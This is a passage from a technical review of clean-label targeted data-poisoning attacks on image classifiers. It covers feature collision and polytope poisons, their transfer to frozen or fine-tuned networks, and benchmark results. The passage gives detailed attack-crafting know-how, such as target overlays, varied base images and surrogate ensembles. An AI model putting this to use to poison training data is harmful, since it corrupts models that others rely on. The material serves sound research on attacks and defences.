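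Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> φ′(*x*<sub>j</sub>) = *A* Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>) + *a* = φ′(*t*).

If the attacker's and victim's feature extractors differ only by a linear map, the attack would transfer perfectly even if every individual feature were different, because only a non-linear difference can move a target from inside the poisons' convex hull to outside it.

Zhu and colleagues argue that different networks must have different features because their accuracies differ, while a given set of features has a single best linear classifier. Two extractors that differed only by an invertible linear transformation would allow exactly the same linear decision rules, so their best heads would be equally accurate. Unequal accuracies therefore point to a stronger conclusion than theirs, that the features differ non-linearly, provided that both heads are the best available.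 The accuracy gap doesn't measure how large that difference is at the poisons.

Evidence on how closely different networks' representations match is mixed. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* that networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images encode the same inputs as rotated versions of a shared representation. If that held exactly for the poisons too, both collisions and polytopes would transfer intact.

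In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a theorem under which two networks that assign identical probabilities to every label on every input must have linearly related features. The theorem requires a "diversity" condition that can hold only if there are more classes than features, so a ten-class head on 512 features fails it. They also prove that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee linearly related features. In their construction, the second network places the class clusters in a different order around the feature space and rearranges the head to match. Both networks can be almost perfectly confident and correct, yet no linear transformation maps one set of features to the other. Among the networks they trained on CIFAR-10, some performed similarly but had substantially dissimilar features.

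The more direct evidence for poisoning comes from images optimised to match another image's features. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the networks' features with an index that equals 1 when one set of vectors is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. On ordinary images, the two networks scored 0.97. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one network gave the noise nearly the same features as a real photograph. Feature collision matches features in the same way, but it also requires the image to keep looking like its original subject, such as a ship.

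The match was much poorer in the other network, where the index comparing the photographs with their optimised counterparts was 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. When the optimisation also pushed the features apart in the second network, the index fell below 0.1. No attacker would do that, so 0.1 is a worst case and a poor guide to typical poisons. The 0.56 to 0.61 range is also an imperfect guide, because poisons are only slightly altered images of real ships. Still, the experiment shows how two networks can agree closely on natural images, as Lu and colleagues found, but disagree on images an attacker has tuned to one of them.

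The target is especially unlikely to stay exactly inside the hull under such disagreement. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, so in a space of several hundred features almost any small error moves the target out of their hull. In high dimensions, even the hull of a very large set of points contains few new ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, computed CIFAR features with a pre-trained ResNet-18 and counted how many of 10,000 test images fell in the hull of 50,000 training images. With 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 92% did, compared with 21% for 20 features and none for 30. The exact guarantee is therefore of little use for a victim with another extractor, and the size of the residual matters much more.

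Zhu and colleagues argue that a polytope tolerates such errors better than a collision does. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the residual in the victim's network is below ρ. A collision then works if the target is in the ball of radius ρ around the nearest poison, while a polytope works anywhere in the larger region within ρ of the poisons' convex hull. In two dimensions, with two poisons 4ρ apart, that region has about 3.5 times the area of the ball.

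The comparison is sound for any fixed set of poisons, because the hull contains every poison and so can't be further from the target than the nearest one. But the two attacks produce different sets of poisons, and those made by collision tend to lie closer to the target. The polytope also adds tolerance only along the few directions in which the poisons spread, and the tolerance in every other direction is still ρ. The value of ρ also varies, because it depends on where the victim's head puts its boundary, which depends on the poisons and the clean frogs nearby. The argument is a good reason to prefer a polytope when errors are large, but it doesn't prove that a polytope will transfer better in a given network.

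Aghakhani and colleagues' argument for centring the target has the same limits. In their two-dimensional drawings, a target in the middle of the hull can move some way in any direction and stay inside. With five poisons in hundreds of dimensions, centring protects the target only against errors within the four dimensions that the poisons span. An error in any other direction adds to the residual, wherever the target started in the hull.

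### What remains to measure

The bound compares the residual in the victim's features with the distance from the poisons to the victim's boundary. Geometry determines neither. The attacker can compute the residual in the surrogates, but its size in a network the attacker has never seen, or in one that has since trained on the poisons, must be measured experimentally.

The success rate can also rise without the poisons' average moving closer to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues found that using more poisons generally did not bring the average closer in the surrogates, but going from three poisons to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 58%. They attribute the gain to the head, because with more poisons near the target, the ships there are more likely to outnumber the clean frogs.

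Even with a shared, frozen extractor, an attack can fail because a limited perturbation budget may not be enough to bring the poisons' features to the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested feature collision and bullseye polytope on a frozen ResNet-18 that the attacker knew. They trained on clean data from 100 random starts and recorded the model's confidence in each test image's correct label over 40 epochs. They then attacked the images with the highest and lowest average confidence, excluding any that a clean run misclassified at the end. Both attacks succeeded much less often on the high-confidence images. Such an image probably lies deep among others of its own class, where the poisons' features must move further to reach it and more clean neighbours keep the boundary from shifting. Proposition 1 treats all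 targets alike once they are in the hull, so it cannot predict which targets an attacker will be able to enclose.

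## What changes inside a network trained on the poisons

Shafahi and colleagues attacked one network whose feature extractor was frozen and another whose layers were all retrained. They measured how far the poison rotated the decision boundary in each. For the retrained network, they also plotted the features of the poison and the target after training.

| | Frozen extractor | End-to-end fine-tuning |
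|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV3, 2,048 features | Small AlexNet, 192 features |
| Training images | 900 dogs and 900 fish | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in ten classes |
| Weights at the start | Pre-trained extractor, random head | Pre-trained extractor and head |
| Training | 100 epochs, learning rate 0.01 | 10 epochs, learning rate 0.0000185 |
| Result with one poison | Succeeded on all 1,099 targets | Failed |
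| Turn of the boundary | 23 degrees on average | Fractions of a degree |

### With a frozen extractor, the boundary turns

In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues targeted all 698 dog and 401 fish test images that remained after they removed duplicates of training images. For each target, they made one poison from an image of the other class, added it to the training set and trained a new head. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and test accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang on the same network and images had succeeded 57% of the time.

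The weight vectors of heads trained with and without the poison differed by an average angle of 23 degrees, and most of this rotation occurred in the first epoch. Because the feature extractor φ is fixed, the head can fit the poison only by moving its boundary past it, which also moves the boundary past the nearby target in feature space. Accuracy on clean images hardly drops, presumably because a boundary in 2,048 dimensions can rotate in many directions without crossing them.

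With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, one image contributes (*p*<sub>c</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub>) φ(*x*) to the gradient for the weight vector of class *c*, where φ(*x*) is the image's feature vector, *p*<sub>c</sub> is the predicted probability of that class, and *y*<sub>c</sub> is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the poison and the target have the same features, they also have the same predicted probabilities, so the poison changes the head exactly as the target would if it were in the training set with the poison's label.

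Shafahi and colleagues don't report the angle between two heads trained only on clean data, so some of the 23 degrees could be ordinary variation between training runs. The attack's success on 1,099 targets is better evidence that the poison moved the boundary around the targets.

### With a trainable extractor, the poison moves

The second network had two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a head. It had already trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and classified every training image correctly, but only 74.5% of test images. Shafahi and colleagues then added a poison and continued training all the layers. The target was a plane, and the base image was a frog instead of the ship used in the earlier example.

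Before this extra training, the poison frog's features overlapped the target plane's, as the attacker intended. The training moved the poison's features back among those of ordinary frogs, but it left the target's among those of other planes and hardly moved the boundary between the classes. The victim therefore learned to label the poison a frog while still classifying the target as a plane.

*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) explains why end-to-end fine-tuning separates the poison from its target. The poison looks like a frog, but the attacker has adjusted its pixels to exploit a flaw in the extractor, which gives it a plane's features. Because the poison is labeled "frog" and the network at first classifies it as a plane, it produces a large training error. In end-to-end fine-tuning, that error changes the extractor as well as the head, which corrects the flaw and returns the poison's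 features to the frogs. The target plane is not in the training set and its features never depended on the flaw, so they stay where they were.

In their account, the correction happens in the shallow layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. The deeper layers then receive a more frog-like signal and place the poison with the other frogs.

This is close to *adversarial training*, a standard defence against evasion attacks. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, and the defence adds such images to the training set with their correct labels. The poison frog is an adversarial example for the clean network, which classifies it as a plane. A victim who fine-tunes on it with the correct label is unknowingly doing adversarial training. A victim with a frozen extractor trains on the same image and label but cannot correct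 the extractor.

### Making the target move too

To make the attack work against fine-tuning, Shafahi and colleagues had to stop training from separating the poison and the target. They began by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image:

new *b* = γ*t* + (1 − γ)*b*.

The attackers first blended the target plane image into each frog base image as a faint watermark. The plane's opacity γ was usually 0.3, making the starting image 30% plane and 70% frog. They then ran the ordinary feature-collision search from the blended image. They also used many poisons, each made from a different base image, so that the network could not fit them all by learning the peculiarities of one frog.

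In the experiments in "Poison Frogs", the success rate rose with the number of poisons, which ranged from 1 to 70 with 30 trials at each setting. With 50 poisons and 30% opacity, the attack caused the network to classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Lower opacity worked less well. For planes and frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 planes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. "Poison Frogs" calls these planes outliers and suggests that the decision boundary can change near such images without affecting many others.

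However, final confidence is only a rough guide to which targets are easy to attack. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching, a different attack, to make networks trained from scratch classify planes as birds. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on planes that clean networks had classified correctly in 99.6% of all epochs across many training runs. It succeeded 90% of the time on planes that clean networks had classified correctly in 92.5% of epochs, even though the networks' average final confidence in those planes was slightly higher. All the planes had very high final confidence, so the result is compatible with the 70% for outliers.

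The overlay makes the poisons much easier to notice. At 30% opacity, a black pixel in the frog image changes by 76 steps out of 255 where the plane image is white. The main benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues allows a change of at most 8. Shafahi and colleagues thought a labeller who did not know the target would usually miss a 30% overlay, but they found a 50% overlay noticeable. The frogs overlaid with planes also looked worse than the dogs overlaid with birds.

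In a successful attack on a fine-tuned victim, the target moved from the planes to the frogs in feature space, along with the poisons. The decision boundary stayed within a fraction of a degree of its old position, whether the victim trained on one poison or many. In a victim with a frozen feature extractor, the target is misclassified because the boundary moves past it.

### Why all three ingredients matter

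In their supplement, Shafahi and colleagues removed one component at a time from an attack with 50 poisons. The target was an image of a plane, and the clean network gave the plane class a probability of about 70%.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlay, varied base images and feature optimisation | Succeeded |
| All poisons made from one base image | Failed |
| No feature optimisation | Failed |
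| No overlay | Failed |

The comparison covers one target, and even the full attack failed on almost half of randomly chosen planes, so a single failure per row is weak evidence. The failure without the overlay is the best supported, because Huang and colleagues also saw it when they repeated the set-up.

The linear model of Kumar and colleagues, used above to describe feature drift, gives a reason to expect this pattern. In that model, how far an image's features move depends on its pixel overlap (the dot product) with each training image, weighted by the error on that training image. Suppose that the original images all have length 1, that different images don't overlap, and that only the poisons have errors, all equal. Suppose also that the head stays still, as it nearly did in the experiment, and ignore the small pixel changes made by the collision search.

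With *k* poisons, the target then moves by an amount proportional to *k*γ. Each poison moves by (1 − γ)² + *k*γ² if the base images all differ, and by *k*[(1 − γ)² + γ²] if they are all the same. For 50 poisons the amounts are:

| | Movement of each poison | Movement of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 30% overlay, varied base images | 5.0 | 15 |
| 30% overlay, one base image | 29 | 15 |
| No overlay, varied base images | 1 | 0 |

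The poisons and the target start at the same point in feature space, and training stops moving the poisons once they are well onto the frog side. The target therefore crosses with them only if it moves at least as far as they do. With varied base images, it moves three times as far, because the plane is the only thing the poisons have in common and the errors on all 50 change how the network represents it. With one base image, the poisons also share the frog, so they reach the frog side when the target is about halfway there. Without the overlay, the target doesn't move at all.

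Feature optimisation matters because it causes the errors that training corrects. Without it, the network may still classify a frog overlaid with a faint plane as a frog, in which case the image produces little error and training on it changes the network little. After optimisation, the network classifies the image as a plane despite its frog label, so training has to move the image's features.

This calculation explains the pattern but not the numbers. It implies that three varied poisons at 30% opacity would be enough, whereas the experiments used about 50 to reach a 60% success rate. One likely reason is that real planes resemble each other, so an update that pushes the target towards the frogs also pushes clean planes that way. Training then corrects the errors on the clean planes, which pulls the target back.

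### How much the plots establish

The plots reduce 192 features to two dimensions. One axis runs between the centres of the two classes, and the other completes a plane that contains the head's weight vector. This choice is sensible because the component along the weight vector determines which side of the boundary an image is on. But two images that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the other 190 dimensions. The plots are therefore better evidence that the poison crossed the boundary than of how close it ended up to ordinary frogs.

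Another limitation is that the angle between weight vectors doesn't depend on the offset *b*, so it wouldn't change if the boundary shifted without turning. In the plotted example, though, the poison's features clearly moved, which a shifted boundary alone couldn't cause.

A more serious difficulty is that the two experiments differ in almost everything. The frozen victim's head started from random weights and trained at a learning rate about 540 times that of the fine-tuned network. Both experiments used the training algorithm Adam, which changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Ten epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 3,900 steps, so a weight in the fine-tuned network could move by only about 0.07. A weight in the frozen victim's head could move further than that in eight steps.

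The same limit applied to the extractor, but an extractor has far more weights than a head, and small changes to many weights can together change the features a lot. A low learning rate may therefore favour the outcome that Shafahi and colleagues observed, in which the features moved and the boundary stayed still. If a victim used a higher learning rate or attached a new head, both might move to some extent.

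The claim about shallow layers has the least support. If the poison's final features change while its pixels stay the same, some layer of the extractor must have changed, but the plots cannot show which. The fully connected layers are a plausible alternative in this network. Assuming full-size CIFAR-10 images and pooling layers that halve the width and height, the first of these has about 1.6 million weights, while the two convolutional layers together have about 107,000. Freezing the convolutional layers and repeating the attack would have tested the claim directly.

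### Later evidence about the layers

Later studies support the idea that collisions exploit flaws in the feature extractor and that training can remove these flaws. The studies don't show which layers change to remove them, because none compares each layer before and after fine-tuning on a feature-collision poison.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of the link to adversarial training in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They used bullseye polytope to attack a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while the victim trained only the head. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials against an ordinary network, but in only 5% of trials when the victim used adversarial training. Adversarial training also lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%.

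They also tried a defence that builds poisons against the current network during training and includes them in the batch with their correct labels. When they used this defence only on the base network, then trained the head normally on poisoned data, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials and accuracy was 89%. In their plots, the poisons no longer gathered around the target. Training on correctly labelled poisons had evidently made the extractor harder to fool, as Shafahi and colleagues would predict. But this defence uses fresh poisons throughout training, together with correctly labelled stand-ins for the target, while an ordinary victim trains on a few fixed poisons and never on the target. The experiment shows that training on poisons can repair the extractor, but not how much a few fixed poisons would repair it.

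*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) indirectly supports the role of the shallow layers. Siddiqui and Breuel reset some layers of trained networks and retrained only those layers on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early layers made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late layers did not. In a ResNet-18, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers. The middle layers mattered more on ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. Adversarial training of the early layers also brought the features of altered images back towards those of ordinary images, which resembles the poison frog's return.

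These results locate the weakness that evasion attacks exploit. A collision poison may exploit the same weakness, but Siddiqui and Breuel retrained layers for hundreds of epochs on large numbers of adversarial images. Ten epochs of gentle training with one poison could correct the error elsewhere in the network, for instance by changing how a later layer responds to the faulty signal.

Among these studies, only Huang and colleagues examined targeted poisons layer by layer, and they used a different attack, MetaPoison. They plotted the features of 50 poisons in a six-layer network trained from scratch. The poisons stayed among images of the target's class until the last convolutional layer, where they and the target moved together into the poisons' class. Plots from successive epochs show the target moving gradually towards that class during training. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues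 that a target can be pulled into another class, but the poisons in this network still resembled the target in the early layers at the end of training. Because the attack succeeded, the plots cannot show how training corrects a network's features when an attack fails.

Huang and colleagues also plotted a successful MetaPoison attack that used five poisons on a fine-tuned network. Before fine-tuning, the poisons did not collide with the target and were not among images of its class. The target still crossed the boundary, so poisons can drag a target across without starting at its position in the final features.

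More recent evidence that training returns the poisons to their labelled class comes from backdoor attacks. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) examines CIFAR-10 networks trained on images that carry a trigger and a false label, and reports that training moves these images' features towards the average of the labelled class. The poison frog also moved towards its labelled class, but its label was correct, so it returned to its true class, while the backdoor images moved away from theirs. The evidence is again a low-dimensional plot of the final features, so it does not show which layers are responsible.

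### What the gradients add

Gradients determine how each training image changes the weights. As shown above, a perfect collision gives the poison the same gradient in the head as a mislabelled copy of the target. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the pixels and intermediate features, which still differ between the poison and the target. A victim with a frozen feature extractor trains only the head, so it uses only the part of the gradient that the attacker has matched, while a fine-tuned victim uses all of it.

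*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching. The attacker adjusts the poisons until their combined gradient, over all layers of a trained network, points in the same direction as the mislabelled target's gradient. In a ResNet-18 trained on such poisons, the average training gradient stayed aligned with the mislabelled target's gradient in every epoch. In a network trained on clean data, the two gradients pointed in opposing directions after the first phase of training, so further training made the attacker's label less likely.

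In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed on their own. About 90% of 500 bullseye poisons belonged to that group when the victim trained only the head, compared with 8% of 500 gradient-matching poisons when the victim trained from scratch. They attribute the gap to the number of values each poison must match, which is far smaller for a head than for a whole network. That is plausible, but the two measurements used different attacks as well as different victim training, so they can't isolate the effect of freezing.

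The size of the gradient matters as well as its direction. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) retrained models with a single poison made by feature collision. In one successful attack, the poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as large as a clean example's. A trained model already fits its clean data, so the clean gradients are small and one misclassified poison can have a large effect. This fits the first step of Shafahi and colleagues' explanation, in which the poison's error drives the change. But the measurement comes from shopping records, for which Hong and colleagues' single-poison tests used logistic regression, a model that consists only of a head and has no extractor to repair.

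They also limited the size of each example's gradient during retraining, which tests whether large gradients help the attack. With a strict limit, the attack's success rate against the shopping model fell from 47% to 9%. Against a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it fell from 50% to 21%, but the limit also reduced that network's accuracy by almost half.

The 50% is surprising, since a single poison had failed against the fine-tuned AlexNet. But Hong and colleagues counted successes more loosely. They tried up to 100 base images for each target and recorded a success if any of the resulting poisons caused a misclassification at any epoch. They also retrained for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.02, with a simpler training algorithm than Adam. So despite the AlexNet result, a single poison can sometimes cause a retrained network to misclassify its target, at least for part of the training.

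## Experiments with frozen extractors the attacker has not seen

If every victim freezes its extractor, the features don't change during training, so differences in attack success must come largely from the victim's choice of extractor. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues tests the same poisons on the attacker's own network and on networks the attacker has not used, so the two cases can be compared directly.

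### One surrogate

Schwarzschild and colleagues pre-trained every extractor on CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those the victim would later learn. The victim then trained a head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class. The attacker used a single ResNet-18 as the surrogate and altered 25 of the 250 base-class images, by at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel. They ran 100 trials of each attack, using the same randomly chosen targets and base images for every attack.

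The victim froze either the attacker's ResNet-18 or a network with a different architecture, VGG11 or MobileNetV2. Switching from ResNet-18 to either of the others changes both the architecture and the weights. To separate these effects, Aghakhani and colleagues tested the poisons that Schwarzschild and colleagues had published on a ResNet-18 with different weights. They also tested the poisons on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, deeper networks of the same family.

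| Victim's frozen extractor | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own ResNet-18 | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 with other weights | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| ResNet-34 | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| VGG11 | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Changing only the extractor's weights removes most of the attack's effect. Bullseye's success rate falls by 75 points, to 10%, when the victim uses the attacker's architecture with different weights. Its average over the four other architectures is 7.5%. For all three attacks, the change of weights accounts for at least 96% of the total drop in success rate. A related architecture doesn't seem to help, since the two deeper ResNets were no easier to attack than VGG11. With 100 trials, a success rate between 6% and 10% has a standard error of two to three points, so these results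 are too noisy to rank the unseen networks.

Some of the remaining successes would probably have happened without the poisons. A ResNet-18 victim in this benchmark labels about 80% of test images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give a random target the attacker's chosen label about 2% of the time without any attack. For VGG11, which is less accurate, the figure is nearly 3%.

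The benchmark's clean-label backdoor attack gives a rough control, because it is meant for victims who train from scratch and does not try to match the target's features. It succeeded in 4% to 7% of trials on the same five unseen networks, almost the same rate as feature collision. The control is imperfect because this attack also pastes a small patch onto the target, which could cause some errors by itself. But the comparison suggests that collision poisons built on one network have little or no effect on another. Bullseye did slightly better, averaging 8% across the five networks.

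This agrees with Nanda and colleagues, who found that two networks can match closely on ordinary photographs but not on images tuned to one of them. The benchmark's poisons are tuned to one network in this way.

The pattern is similar on TinyImageNet. The attacker's VGG16 was pre-trained on 100 of the 200 classes, and the victim trained a head on the other 100. The attacker altered 250 images, half of the base class. When the victim used the attacker's extractor, collision succeeded in 49% of trials, convex polytope in 14% and bullseye in 100%. When the victim used ResNet-34 or MobileNetV2, the success rates averaged 2%, 1% and 10.5%. With 100 possible labels, a clean model would rarely give a target one particular wrong label by accident, so most of bullseye's 10.5% must be real transfer.

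Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. In the preprint by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the main table gives 22% for collision and 33% for convex polytope on the attacker's own CIFAR extractor, but an appendix gives 16% and 24%. The final paper has the same discrepancy. The higher figures are probably the intended ones, because they also appear in a separate appendix experiment and on the results page that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain. That page lists 32% for collision on unseen TinyImageNet extractors, where the paper has 2%. The 32% is almost certainly wrong, because the paper's 2% has an error margin used only for fewer than five successes. The bullseye figures agree everywhere.

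### When a shared extractor is not enough

Collision and convex polytope attacks failed in most trials even on the attacker's own network. One likely reason is the small perturbation budget. Another is that the benchmark's victims randomly crop and mirror their training images, including the poisons. The head therefore learns partly from features the attacker never computed, so Proposition 1 does not strictly apply.

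In a separate experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues show how sensitive the features are to such changes. They followed the original convex polytope set-up, with five poisons among 500 images and a perturbation budget of a tenth of the brightness range. The attack succeeded in 88% of trials when the victim froze the attacker's ResNet-18, but success fell to 40% when they mirrored the target photograph before the victim classified it.

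How the shared extractor was trained also matters. In the 88% result, it was trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, without cropping or mirroring. Schwarzschild and colleagues then tried extractors trained on CIFAR-10 with cropping, mirroring and stochastic gradient descent, which is more commonly used for such networks. The success rate fell to 12% according to their appendix, or 19% according to their main text. It rose to 100% with extractors trained on CIFAR-100, even with the same augmentation and training algorithm.

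A plausible explanation is that the extractors differ in how well they already separate the victim's classes. The augmented CIFAR-10 networks reached 95% test accuracy, against 87% for the others, so they probably kept frogs and ships further apart. A network trained on CIFAR-100 was never trained to distinguish frogs from ships, so the poisons may have a shorter distance to cover.

The size of the victim's dataset matters too. In the benchmark setting, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisons at 1% of the training images and varied the total. Convex polytope succeeded in 33% of trials with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, but in only 4% with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision showed no clear trend and succeeded in 18% of trials at the largest size.

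A 2026 replication by Han and colleagues came close to that last figure. It followed the benchmark's protocol, with 500 poisons, a ResNet-18 that the attacker knew, and 20 trials per setting. At the benchmark's perturbation budget, collision succeeded in 15% of trials and bullseye in all of them. Doubling the budget raised collision's success rate to 25%, and a budget of 22 steps raised it to 35%, while bullseye's stayed between 95% and 100%. Bullseye's advantage on a known extractor is therefore well supported. But neither these experiments nor those of Xu, Zhang and colleagues in 2025 tested collision or bullseye poisons on a frozen extractor that the attacker did not know.

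### Many surrogates

An attacker without the victim's weights can build poisons on many networks at once, hoping that an arrangement that holds in all of them will also hold in the victim's. Zhu and colleagues did this in their frog-and-ship experiment with 18 surrogates and five poisons, testing the same 50 frogs as targets, one at a time, on each of eight victims. Feature collision succeeded on at most half of the targets, whichever network the victim froze. Convex polytope succeeded on nearly half or more for most victims.

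Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the experiment with bullseye. The version that averages three feature computations per round beat convex polytope by a mean of 7.4 points over the whole optimisation, a margin that partly reflects how quickly bullseye works. When both attacks stopped after 800 rounds, basic bullseye succeeded in 42.5% of trials and convex polytope in 37.25%.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* summarises the original result as a 50% success rate in black-box settings. Most of the victims were gray-box, so the attacker knew more than "black-box" implies.

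Frogs and ships were also a fairly easy pair to attack. Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with five targets each, and the attack succeeded 41% of the time on average, against 47% for frogs mislabelled as ships. It was much less successful when the attacker wanted the target labelled as an airplane or a deer.

They also tried to make the victim label cars as frogs, using photographs from another source that showed 14 cars from all sides. Poisons built around the average features of five views of a car succeeded on 49.6% of the views the attacker had not used, more than 16 points better than the same number of poisons built around a single view.

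These rates are far above the benchmark's 10% for a ResNet-18 with new weights. Several conditions differ, but some of them can explain only part of the gap:

- **Perturbation budget.** With 18 surrogates and a budget of 0.03, about the same as the benchmark's, bullseye still succeeded in 33% of trials.
- **Choice of classes.** The average over all pairs was only about six points below the frog-and-ship figure.
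- **Share of poisons.** The attacker altered a tenth of the base class in both experiments.

That leaves the number of surrogates and the pre-training as the main possible explanations. Zhu and colleagues trained their victims' extractors on CIFAR-10 itself, while the benchmark used extractors trained on CIFAR-100.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the effect of the number of surrogates within the benchmark by building poisons on several architectures at once. The table gives success rates on the victims they list as black-box, again with 2,500 training images.

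| Poisons | Collision, one surrogate | Collision, ensemble | Convex polytope, one surrogate | Convex polytope, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

With one surrogate, extra poisons make little difference on unseen networks. Convex polytope did no better with 250 poisons than with 50, and collision reached only 17% with 250, against 93% on the attacker's own network. Extra poisons help when they are in roughly the right place in the victim's feature space, and an ensemble seems to put them there for more networks. But using an ensemble lowered collision's success rate on the attacker's own network from 59% to 40% with 100 poisons.

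The 69% is the highest success rate in the benchmark on supposedly unseen extractors, but it is doubtful that they were unseen. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not list the members of the ensemble, but the CIFAR-100 networks they list as trained have only three architectures: ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. The black-box victims are VGG11 and MobileNetV2, so any ensemble of "several architectures" drawn from the three must include at least one victim's architecture, and could include a victim's exact weights.

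The results also suggest that the convex polytope ensemble included at least one black-box victim's architecture. With 50 poisons, it did equally well on the known network and on the black-box victims, at 22%, which would be surprising otherwise. The error margin on the 69% fits 100 trials, but two victims with 100 trials each would give 200, so the figure may come from a single network.

The ensemble results are therefore good evidence that an attacker gains from including the victim's architecture in the ensemble, but weak evidence of transfer to an architecture the attacker has never used. The two black-box victims in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet121, are a better test of such transfer because neither architecture was among the 18 surrogates.

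### Pre-training images in common

All the surrogates so far were trained on the same images as the victims' extractors. A real attacker may know that a company's network recognises animals and vehicles but not have the photographs it was trained on.

Aghakhani and colleagues split CIFAR-10 so that the victims and surrogates were pre-trained on separate sets of images, each with 2,400 per class. The success rates of the convex polytope and bullseye attacks both fell to between 20% and 25%, and bullseye lost nearly all of its lead. When half of the surrogates' images were also in the victims' set, bullseye still led by six to nine percentage points, depending on the version.

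The victims and surrogates also had half as many pre-training images as in the main experiment, so the missing overlap alone does not explain the fall to 20–25%. The half-overlap and no-overlap conditions used the same number of pre-training images, so it is better evidence that overlap matters that bullseye loses its lead when the overlap falls from half to none. This loss also fits the geometry, because centring the target gives little protection if surrogates that share no images with the victim produce larger errors outside the few directions in which the poisons spread.

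Zhu and colleagues had run a similar test of convex polytope with 12 surrogates from four architectures. When the surrogates and victims shared no training images, the poisons transferred better to large networks such as DenseNet121 than to small ones such as MobileNetV2. They suggest that large networks overfit their training images more. This is puzzling, because overfitting to images the attacker does not have should make a network's features harder to predict. They also remark that victims that generalise well are more vulnerable when the extractor is frozen. This is more convincing, because two networks that have both learned the general differences between frogs and ships may produce more similar features than two that have memorised different photographs.

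Even the no-overlap test gives the attacker an advantage. Both sets of images come from the same dataset, with the same ten classes and the same small image size, and the surrogates included most of the victims' architectures.

### Why the attack fails on a particular frog

Aghakhani and colleagues attribute most failures to clean frogs that are close to the target in the victim's feature space. Their tests with different perturbation sizes and numbers of poisons support this explanation.

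| Largest change per pixel | Success of bullseye, five poisons |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5% |
| 0.03 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 42.5% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 43% |

Allowing larger changes stops helping at about 0.05. Beyond that point, the poisons' average gets no closer to the target in the surrogates either. The remaining obstacle is the difference between the surrogates and the victim's network, which altering the ships more visibly does not reduce.

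Adding more poisons helps, probably because they can outnumber the frogs near the target. With a budget of 0.1, the success rate kept rising beyond ten poisons and reached 75% with 25, which is half of the ships in the victim's dataset.

Nearby frogs cannot be the whole explanation, though. The target presumably has close neighbours of its own class in the attacker's network too, yet bullseye succeeded there in 85% of the benchmark's trials. The frogs matter more on an unseen extractor probably because the mismatch between the networks makes the poisons land further from the target, so that clean frogs are closer to it than the poisons are.

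A target can lie close to individual poisons and still be classified correctly. Zhu and colleagues draw a two-dimensional example in which two poisons are the training points closest to the target, but the best linear boundary still puts the target in its own class. The boundary depends on where all the training points lie, and two poisons on the same side of the target may not move it far enough to misclassify the target.

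A direct test of this account would measure the residual in the victims' networks and compare it with the distance to the nearest frogs. Zhu and colleagues tracked the attack's loss, which is based on the residual, in both surrogates and victims, but they show it for only one target. For that target, leaving dropout on while building the poisons lowered the victims' loss considerably for convex polytope and also lowered it for collision. We would expect this if dropout makes the poisons depend less on the details of any single surrogate.

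### How far a similar extractor can stand in for a shared one

Convex polytope results from three papers are roughly comparable. In each row below, the attacker placed five poisons among 500 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of a tenth of the brightness range, and the victim froze an extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's surrogates | Victim's extractor | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
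| The victim's own ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 88% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
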